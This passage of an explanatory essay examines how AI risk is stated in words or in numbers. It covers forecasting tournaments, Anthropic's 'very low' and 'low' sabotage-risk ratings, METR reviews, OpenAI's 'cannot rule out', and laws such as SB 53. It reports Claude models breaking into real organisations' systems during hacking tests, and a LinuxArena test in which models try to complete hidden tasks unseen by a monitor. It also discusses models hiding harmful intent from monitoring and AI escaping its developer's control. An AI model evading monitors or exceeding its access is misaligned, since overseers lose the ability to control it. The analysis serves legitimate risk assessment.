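The lead varies from event to event. If the event doesn't happen, F gains a tiny amount, ε² − p². G gave the event a higher probability, so if it does happen, F loses far more, about 2(ε − p). The event happens with probability p, so the variance of the lead is about 4p(ε − p)², which averages ε³/3.

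After n events, F's expected total lead is n times the average lead, and its standard deviation is the square root of n times the variance. F has about a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected total is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. This gives

n = 1.645² × variance ÷ (average lead)² = 2.71 × (ε³/3) ÷ (ε²/3)² = 8.1/ε.

With the log score, the average lead and the variance both come to about ε/4, so

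n = 2.71 × (ε/4) ÷ (ε/4)² = 10.8/ε.

These formulas count only events rarer than ε. If probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, only one event in a hundred is that rare, so F and G need a hundred times as many questions.

| Questions | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| The same, with all probabilities equally common | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
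| The same, with every event rarer than 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |

A simple count supports the bottom row. If 1,080 events have probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about five should happen. If G's forecasts of 1% are right, about eleven should. That gap is just large enough to be hard to explain by luck. The formula is only approximate when so few events are expected to happen, and a more careful calculation raises both figures in the bottom row by about a quarter.

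A tournament could collect a thousand rare events by asking every month, for instance, whether the government of each of about 200 countries will fall to a coup. Someone who exaggerates more than G would be easier to catch. If he gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million, probably none will happen. Had 1% been right, the chance of none happening would have been only 5%.

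Very small probabilities are much harder to tell apart. By the same reasoning, it would take about 30,000 cases without a single occurrence to cast doubt on a forecast of one in 10,000 but not on a forecast of one in a million. The tournament data that Friedman and colleagues used covered 380 questions.

F and G are also unrealistically accurate on all other questions. Real forecasters make errors on ordinary questions, and those errors would hide the difference in how they treat rare events unless someone scored the rare events separately. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) reports simulated tournaments in which 100 questions were too few to reliably show differences in long-term accuracy, because luck in the outcomes overwhelmed those differences.

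Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes forecasters towards high estimates. They think an unsure forecaster should pick the higher end of his range, because the log score penalises a mistaken 0% so heavily. They are more accurate in a footnote, where they say that the score rewards him for reporting the average of his range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say 0.5%. That estimate isn't exaggerated, but a reader who sees only 0.5% won't know that the forecaster thinks there is an even chance the risk is just one in a million.

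### Whether skill at forecasting carries over to AI

Even a perfect record on a thousand rare events might not tell us much about how well a forecaster can judge the risk from AI. A forecaster can learn to give coups low probabilities by counting past coups, but there are no past superintelligences to count. Narayanan and Kapoor raised the same doubt about people who are good at predicting elections.

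The 2022 tournament that produced the superforecasters' 0.38% had 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 that had known answers. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so these results give no reason to move towards either the low or the high estimates of extinction.

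This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since 38 questions may be too few to show who is more accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field did about equally well, and individuals in neither group did better than a simple forecast that current trends would continue.

The superforecasters were bad at predicting AI progress. On average, they gave a 9.7% chance to the progress that occurred on four tests of AI, compared with 24.6% from the experts. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did, and the experts gave 8.6%. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%. It doesn't show that 3% is right, because someone can be right about how fast AI will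 improve and wrong about whether it will kill people.

The tournament also asked people to predict one another's forecasts, so that they could be scored without waiting until 2100. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters in the top fifth at this task put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that those who best understand other people's arguments see less danger.

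A less flattering explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. If most forecasts in a group are low, someone who puts the risk at 32% and assumes others agree will predict the group's forecasts badly, while someone who puts it at 1% will predict them well, whichever of them is right about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method has worked elsewhere, such as in predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, but they point out that the tournament's median forecasts are now public, so participants in a future tournament could score well by repeating them.

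### Reasons

If scores can't show who is right, reasons matter more. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster with someone who quotes odds on the Kentucky Derby. That person owes nobody an explanation, because people are free to ignore the odds. But a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast owes them an explanation, as the previous section described.

A number can help people ask for reasons. "Why 10% and not 1%?" is a sharper question than "Why a serious possibility?", and an expert who reached 10% by multiplying the probabilities of several steps can show which step matters most. For example, some estimates of the computing power that human-level AI would need assume that it must perform about as many calculations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor think this assumption is tenuous, and they can argue with it because the forecasters wrote it down. But an expert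 can also give a number instead of reasons and expect people to accept it because of his reputation.

Words can make a biased assessment easier to defend. In *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, the accounting researcher David Piercey (2009) ran an experiment in an accounting setting, where people often want to reach an optimistic view. Their assessments in words were more biased than their assessments in numbers, yet people thought the worded ones were easier to justify. Someone who had called a bad result "somewhat possible" could later claim, if it happened, that the phrase had meant something else, and the new meaning was close enough to the old one that the claim didn't look like a complete reversal.

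This is the best evidence for Kent's charge that vague phrases protect the writer, although accountants deal with smaller stakes and more familiar risks than AI researchers do. Requiring people to write down their reasons may not solve the problem. Piercey's dissertation, *Somewhat Possible or Substantial Doubt?* (2006), examined the working papers in which auditors justify their conclusions, and its findings suggest that documentation rules have unintended effects when auditors assess risk in words. AI companies that rate their own models' risks in words have at least as strong a motive as auditors to reach a reassuring answer.

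Numbers can still be biased. A person who wants to launch a product can write 1% as easily as "low". But if the product causes a disaster, he can't claim that he meant 30% when he wrote 1%.

### Contradictions and changes of mind

The clearest advantage of numbers is that critics can check them for inconsistency. Suppose an expert says in one interview that there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036, and in another that there is an 8% chance that AI either kills everyone or takes permanent control by 2050. The second event includes the first, so it can't be less likely, and at least one of the figures must be wrong. If he had called the first "a real risk" and the second "a significant risk", critics couldn't have shown that he had contradicted himself. The sceptic's figures about the power grid in the previous section were also inconsistent, but this was only clear after multiplying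 them.

Numbers also make changes over time easier to see. Anyone could ask Metaculus's users why they had gone from 45% to 70% in two weeks, but someone who said "not zero" could raise his private estimate fiftyfold while still saying the same thing.

A number with a moving deadline can still conceal a change. Suppose Hubinger had meant exactly 10% for the decade to 2036 and thought the risk was the same every year. If five years then passed safely, the chance for the rest of his decade would be

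1 − √0.9 = 5.1%.

If he said "10% by 2036" in 2031, he would have to believe that the yearly risk had roughly doubled, and people could ask him why. If he instead repeated "10% within the next decade", he would mean by 2041, and his view of the yearly risk would not have changed. The two statements sound almost the same, so a critic needs the end date as well as the percentage.

Critics can also make too much of small changes. The purpose of holding experts to their numbers is to notice a change from 2% to 20%, and nobody should demand a public explanation if Grace's 19% became 21% the next day. An expert can avoid such demands by rounding or giving a range.

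### Credibility and blame

Experts may worry that a precise figure will make them look foolish. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested what happens to experts' credibility when an event they thought unlikely happens. In their first experiment, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist said that the lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, that there was a 20% likelihood of it, or both. Participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy he seemed, learned that the lava had gone further, and rated him again.

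The expert lost credibility in every version, most with the word alone and least with the number alone. Adding a number after the word, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)", did little to preserve his credibility. People considered him more correct when the number came first. In a second experiment, on floods and forest fires, a range of 10–30% preserved the expert's credibility as well as 20% did, and in a third, a narrower range made no difference. The format had no overall effect on whether people said they would evacuate a city or how much they would pay for insurance. Jenkins and colleagues think "unlikely" does badly because it focuses people on the event not happening, so they are more surprised when it does.

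The volcano experiment tested only forecasts that seemed to have failed. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) also tested ones that seemed to succeed. Its 258 participants imagined a financial adviser who said that a share was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or had "about a 20% chance" of it. When the share rose, people found the adviser more credible if he had used the number, which agrees with the volcano experiment. When it fell, they found him more credible if he had said "unlikely". The format made no difference when he had said "likely" or "about a 70% chance".

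So an adviser who cares only about his reputation has a reason to use words instead of numbers. An event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times in five, and each time he will look better for having said "unlikely" than "20%". The incentive is even stronger with extinction, because an audience can only see it not happen. If these results carry over to AI, an expert who calls extinction "very unlikely" will look better every year than one who says 5%, even if they mean the same thing.

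Collins and Mandel's second experiment suggests why. Participants thought that words conveyed the adviser's implied recommendation more clearly than numbers did, and that numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. Collins and Mandel advise experts to give the forecast as a number and then argue separately for a course of action. An AI researcher could follow this advice by saying "5%, and I think that is far too high to accept".

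Experts also have reason to fear blame whichever way they err. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong", in which critics attack intelligence agencies for missing a danger and then for raising a false alarm. American agencies failed to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 1969, a senator had complained in a single speech that the agencies had overestimated the number of Soviet missiles and later underestimated it, and Smith conceded both points.

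An analyst who expects criticism for any clear answer may write "possible" or nothing at all, and AI researchers could do the same. A researcher who saw newspapers change Hubinger's deadline to 2030 might reasonably keep her own estimate private. If many did so, the public would hear only from people who are very confident or don't mind criticism, and would get a distorted picture of what researchers believe. Pressing experts for numbers could then leave the public less well informed.

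Accountability doesn't always have this effect. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for their results, their methods, both or neither. Those who were accountable for either or both forecast more accurately than those accountable for neither, and accountability for results improved accuracy. But each participant made many forecasts, so one bad miss mattered much less than it would for an expert whose only famous forecast is about extinction.

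Tetlock and Mellers propose that political opponents agree in advance on how to measure accuracy, so that neither side can change the test after seeing the result. Critics of AI forecasts could do the same by judging an expert on twenty forecasts rather than on the one that made headlines.

### Checks that don't require a catastrophe

Those twenty forecasts would have to be about events that happen sooner than a catastrophe and that people would survive to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, with separate records for AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It concedes that nobody has yet worked out how to extend these methods to long-range questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of milestones, because there are enough of them to measure forecasters'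 skill.

Milestones need exact definitions, which can make them less relevant. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay in 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought policymakers could learn very little from such a forecast.

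Most milestones also test only part of what people disagree about. The two researchers described earlier both had a p(doom) of 12%, but one expected superintelligence soon and the other thought it would be very dangerous if it came. Forecasts of exam results could show which of them understands the pace of progress. To test their views of the danger, they would have to forecast warning signs, such as whether an AI system will escape its developer's control for more than a week by a given date.

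An expert can also state in advance what would change his mind, and by how much. Suppose he puts the risk of AI catastrophe by 2040 at 10%. He gives a 30% chance that someone will use AI to shut down a national power grid for a day before 2029, and says that this would raise his estimate to 20%. His estimate if there is no such attack must then be

(0.10 − 0.30 × 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 5.7%.

If there has been no attack by 2029 and he still says 10%, he may have a good reason, such as unexpectedly fast progress in AI, but he should explain why. He should publish the new figure with its date and keep the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline of 2040, so that readers can compare it with the old one.

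Someone who refuses to give a probability can accept some of these checks. Ibrahim could keep saying "not zero" and also name an event that would lead her to ask Google DeepMind to stop training larger models. If the event happened and she didn't ask, anyone could point that out. But if it didn't happen, nobody could tell whether she should be less worried, because she would never have said how likely she thought the event was.

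## Risk words in AI companies' reports and in law

AI companies rate the dangers of their models in words, and these ratings help them decide what to build and release. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and a risk report on all its models every few months. Both rate the risk that a model will act against its developer's intentions in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic has called this sabotage risk, misalignment risk and alignment risk.

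*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) used almost the same phrase, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on a model called Mythos Preview, used a different one.

| Date | Claude models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible |
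| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | all models | low |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | low |

Anthropic thought the risk rose in April but kept the words "very low", so the phrase covers at least two levels of risk. It added that the risk was "higher than for previous models", but readers could not tell from this whether the risk had risen by a tenth or become ten times as high.

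Later ratings also depend on earlier ones. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic pointed out that it had already rated the risk from a more capable model, Fable 5, as "very low", and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying traits. The argument is reasonable, but a reader who doesn't know what "very low" meant for Fable 5 won't know what it means for Opus 5 either.

### What "very low" means

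Anthropic came closest to a definition in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that "very low but not negligible" meant that the models posed no "significant risk" of acting on their own in ways that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. But "significant" is also undefined, and could mean one in ten or one in a million. In Anthropic's report, Bowman and colleagues did not claim to have shown that the risk was below a level fixed in advance.

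Anthropic is more exact about the size of the harm. A footnote to the February report gives the example of a model that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% without sabotage and 15% with it. If "very low" means a 1 in 20 chance of sabotage, the model adds 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400, to the chance of a catastrophe. If it means 1 in 100,000, the model adds 1 in 2 million.

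Anthropic also says in the February report that it considers both the risk its models add to the risk from other companies' models and the risk there would be if every company behaved as Anthropic does. The second could be much larger than the first. Readers can't tell which one a single phrase in a summary table describes.

The words aren't always consistent within a document either. The February table rates three of its four dangers "very low", with or without "but not negligible", and the fourth "low", but the sentence below it calls all four "low". In the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) called alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, and corrected the summary on 25 June. Someone reading only the summary could not have spotted the mistake. When Anthropic deliberately changed the rating from "very low" to "low" in August, the news site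 Axios led with the change.

Anthropic used the February ratings to justify continuing its work, writing that with the risks this low, its development of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". But it published no figure for the risks or the benefits. Someone who takes "very low" to mean 1 in 20 could accept all of Anthropic's evidence and still reject its conclusion.

### Multiplying words

In April, Anthropic explained that a model must both attempt a harmful action and succeed at it. It therefore judged separately how likely Mythos Preview was to try and how likely its safeguards were to fail. In August it set out a fuller method, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through step by step. Anthropic considers misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears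 only in certain situations. For each of these,

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards don't prevent.

Anthropic filled in this numerical formula with words. It called unknown misalignment across most situations "very unlikely" and said that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. Suppose a reader takes "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards would prevent 60% of the harm, leaving 40%. If "very unlikely" means 5%, the product of the first and last terms is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. If it means 0.1%, the product is 0.04%. Anthropic concluded from several such steps that the total was "very low", but readers can't check that conclusion as they could check a multiplication.

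Mowshowitz agrees that the formula is true by definition but doesn't know how anyone could measure the terms. He also rejects "somewhat likely". He argues that if a model is misaligned in most situations and nobody has noticed, the safeguards have already failed to detect it and probably won't prevent the harm.

Anthropic does give numbers for some parts of the argument. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results from LinuxArena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitoring system noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, against an older monitor. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at evading its oversight. These figures help estimate whether an attempt would succeed, but not how often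 the model would make one unprompted, because the test tells it to try.

### Why the rating rose

The August change followed a series of accidents in tests of hacking ability. Claude models that were meant to have no internet access had it, and three times they broke into real organisations' systems. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic found this out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. He thinks this undermines the company's argument that it would notice if its models misbehaved.

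Anthropic said the incidents had made it less certain, but did not say they had shown the risk to be higher. It thought its arguments probably still supported a rating below "low". The "low" rating in August therefore reflected both the danger and Anthropic's confidence in its own reasoning. American intelligence analysts are not allowed to put a judgment of risk and their confidence in that judgment in the same sentence.

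Doubt can legitimately raise a probability. Suppose Anthropic's arguments imply a risk of 1 in 10,000 if they are sound, and the risk is 1 in 100 if they are not. If there is a 1% chance that they are unsound, the overall risk is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or about 1 in 5,000.

If the incidents raise that chance to 10%, the overall risk becomes about 1 in 900, even though the arguments haven't changed. Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion in words, saying that even if he had accepted Anthropic's main claims, he would still have rated the risk "low" rather than "very low" because the whole analysis might be wrong.

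Attention to the rating may have distracted people from other parts of the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the most serious disclosure concerned biological weapons. Anthropic runs automatic filters to stop its models from helping people make them, but from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not cover these conversations with contractors. In February 2026, during this gap, Anthropic listed the filters among its safeguards and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". A percentage would not have revealed the gap either, but the list of safeguards let readers see which rating to doubt once they learned of the gap.

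In September, Anthropic called the same risk "low, but still not negligible". It may have meant that the risk had risen, or it may have used "low" loosely, as it did in the February summary.

### What outside reviewers can confirm

METR has reviewed several of these ratings. In its review (2026) of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR's agreement is useful evidence, but it and Anthropic could have approved the phrase with very different odds in mind, as the members of Kent's board did in 1951.

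METR was more critical of the "very low" rating for the risk from automated research, which is that AI systems speed up science and technology so much that societies can't adapt. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had based the rating mainly on a survey of 16 members of staff. METR could make this criticism without knowing what "very low" meant, because the survey was weak support for any confident rating. By August, Anthropic had raised this rating to "low" too. It was less confident than before, partly because its models had become too capable for its most concrete tests and partly because it saw early signs that research might be speeding up.

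METR also tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic described the findings as "consistent with" its rating of low risk from automated research. METR had access for ten working days and ran three evaluations, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. In a footnote, METR added that it did not intend its work to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's summary might have thought METR had endorsed the rating.

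Nobody outside Anthropic formally reviewed the August report before it came out. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to ask for an external review but had not used it.

### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Critical, the highest level in the company's safety framework, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) mentions that OpenAI was slowing its work on Astra for this reason. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

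In the 25 days between the two statements, a reader could infer very little from the words alone. OpenAI might not have finished its tests, or it might have finished them and found that Astra was close to the threshold. "Cannot rule out" would have been true whether the chance that Astra had reached the threshold was 2% or 90%, and it would have looked just as correct if Astra had not reached it.

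OpenAI's actions were more informative. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger security controls, even though pausing work puts a company at a disadvantage against its rivals. A reader could infer that OpenAI thought the chance was high enough to justify the pause. But even a modest chance might have been enough, since a mistake could have been very harmful.

"Cannot rule out" works better as a rule for taking precautions than as a forecast. As a rule, it means that a company must treat a model as dangerous until the company has shown otherwise. Anthropic applies a similar rule to biology. It says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with basic training make a known weapon, so it applies the safeguards for a model that could. But nobody can rule anything out completely, so somebody has to decide how small a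 chance can be ignored, and neither company has said how small that is.

The Critical level describes what a model can do. The risk of catastrophe also depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well other people's defences work, so even an exact probability that Astra would reach Critical would not have been a probability of catastrophe.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to the climate panel's reports. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries support it. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the 2026 edition, current systems lack the abilities this would require but are improving in relevant ways, and experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

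The 2025 edition described the disagreement more fully. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. The report has no scale that turns "likely" or "modest" into percentages.

Bengio's team had good reason not to give a single likelihood, since the climate panel tells its authors to avoid one when evidence is limited and experts disagree. But words like "implausible" and "likely" don't show how widely experts' estimates vary, and the team could have reported that range without endorsing any of the estimates.

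### "Foreseeable and material risk"

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's advanced AI model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law puts numbers on the harm but describes its likelihood only in words, whereas people who state a p(doom) often give a number for the likelihood of an event they describe only in words.

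SB 53 does not say how probable a "foreseeable" or "material" risk must be, but American courts have long experience with both words. In *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 case about what companies must tell shareholders, the Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and magnitude. By that test, a 0.1% chance of killing thousands of people could be material even though a 0.1% chance of a small fine would not be. A court interpreting SB 53 doesn't have to use the test, but it shows that a word can let courts weigh severity, which a fixed probability cut-off of, say, 1% would not.

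Unlike a subjective probability, "foreseeable" also sets a standard that doesn't depend on what one person believes. Even if a careless executive sincerely puts the risk at 0.01%, a court can still ask whether a competent developer would have seen the danger, and can examine test results and internal emails to find out.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in 2025, which would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". In American negligence law, judges sometimes decide what is unreasonable with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A person who skips a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the loss. If the precaution removes all the risk, this is the same as the earlier condition for when a safety measure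 is worth taking. The governor and legislature later agreed on amendments that removed the ban and largely adopted California's approach, including the phrase "foreseeable and material risk". The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

Both laws mainly require companies to explain themselves. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but it chooses its own thresholds for when a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can fine it up to $1 million per violation. Violations include materially false or misleading statements about the risk, unless those statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A prosecutor would struggle to show that "very low" was false, because they would first have to establish what it meant.

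Companies can also use the same words in different senses for different audiences. Anthropic says in its February report that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for dangers such as threats to humanity's existence, and that it deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents. An incident that killed 60 people would count under SB 53 but might be far too small to count under Anthropic's plain meaning. Readers therefore can't conclude from "low" in the risk report that the risk is low as SB 53 defines it.

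The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a probability. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of the harm from each major risk. But they can give the estimate in numbers, words or both. The code's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a table entry that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. The code doesn't define "unlikely". A company that had calculated a probability of 5 to 10% could publish that range or just write "unlikely", which would be harder to challenge.

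### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators also use words, but they attach numbers to them. American and European rules require any airliner system failure that would cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable". European guidance uses the scale below, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, uses the same limit for "extremely improbable", the lowest grade.

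| Term | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Probable | more than 1 in 100,000 |
| Remote | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million |
| Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 billion |
| Extremely improbable | less than 1 in 1 billion |

Unlike the climate panel's terms, these distinguish between very small risks. Regulators derived the limit of one in a billion from past accidents. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the one in 10 million equally among them:

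1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The figure of 100 was an assumption, which the guidance describes as arbitrary. The target is still useful because every manufacturer has to meet the same one and engineers can test designs against it.

Engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the failure rates of parts, because flying a new airliner for a billion hours would take one aircraft about 114,000 years. If two separate computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, provided the failures are independent. If 1% of the first computer's failures have a cause that also disables the second, the chance rises to one in 10 million, which is 100 times the limit of one in a billion. The rules therefore also forbid designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability.

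A numerical limit doesn't help if engineers put a failure in the wrong category. When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would respond within seconds if a new flight-control system wrongly pushed the nose down. It therefore did not classify this failure as catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019 after the system activated wrongly, and 346 people died.

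This method is hard to apply to AI because nobody assembles a language model from parts with known failure rates. Anthropic's two questions, whether a model will attempt harm and whether the safeguards will stop it, resemble the two computers, but the answers aren't independent because a model that intends harm may also try to hide it from the monitoring system. Multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent could greatly understate the risk.

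### Proposed numerical limits for AI

Some researchers still want a limit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has asked AI companies to prove that they can keep the annual risk of losing control below one in 100 million, which he compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors. If loss of control killed everyone, a risk at that limit would mean about 80 expected deaths a year. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year if the risk is constant, which is roughly a million times Russell's limit.

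One objection is that nobody can show that an AI system meets such a limit. Russell might reply that this is a reason not to build the system, since companies should have to prove that a dangerous technology is safe before building it. Narayanan and Kapoor would disagree, since they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. A limit of one in 100 million would in practice ban the most advanced AI until safety science improved. People should debate whether they want such a ban, and knowing the proposed limit makes that easier.

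Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who study AI governance, suggested a compromise in 2024. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, for example a certain chance per year of an accident that kills more than a given number of people. It would then work out which abilities could raise a model's risk above that limit, and base its everyday decisions mainly on tests for those abilities. They thought risk estimates were still too unreliable for a company to base release decisions directly on them. Outsiders could then at least ask why the company thought an ability corresponded to a given level of risk.

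Anthropic already uses some numerical thresholds for abilities. In one test, a model has to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers have solved. The company thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. According to Mowshowitz, an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The scores show that Model 2 is closer to the threshold, even though both systems fall under the same rating of "low".

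Companies can still move their own thresholds. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses one but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore the result. He grants that strict rules sometimes need loosening, but he wants companies to follow them even when doing so has downsides, because they agreed to them before they knew which model would be affected. Aircraft manufacturers face less of this temptation because the regulator sets the limit of one in a billion, and they can't change it when a new design fails to meet it.
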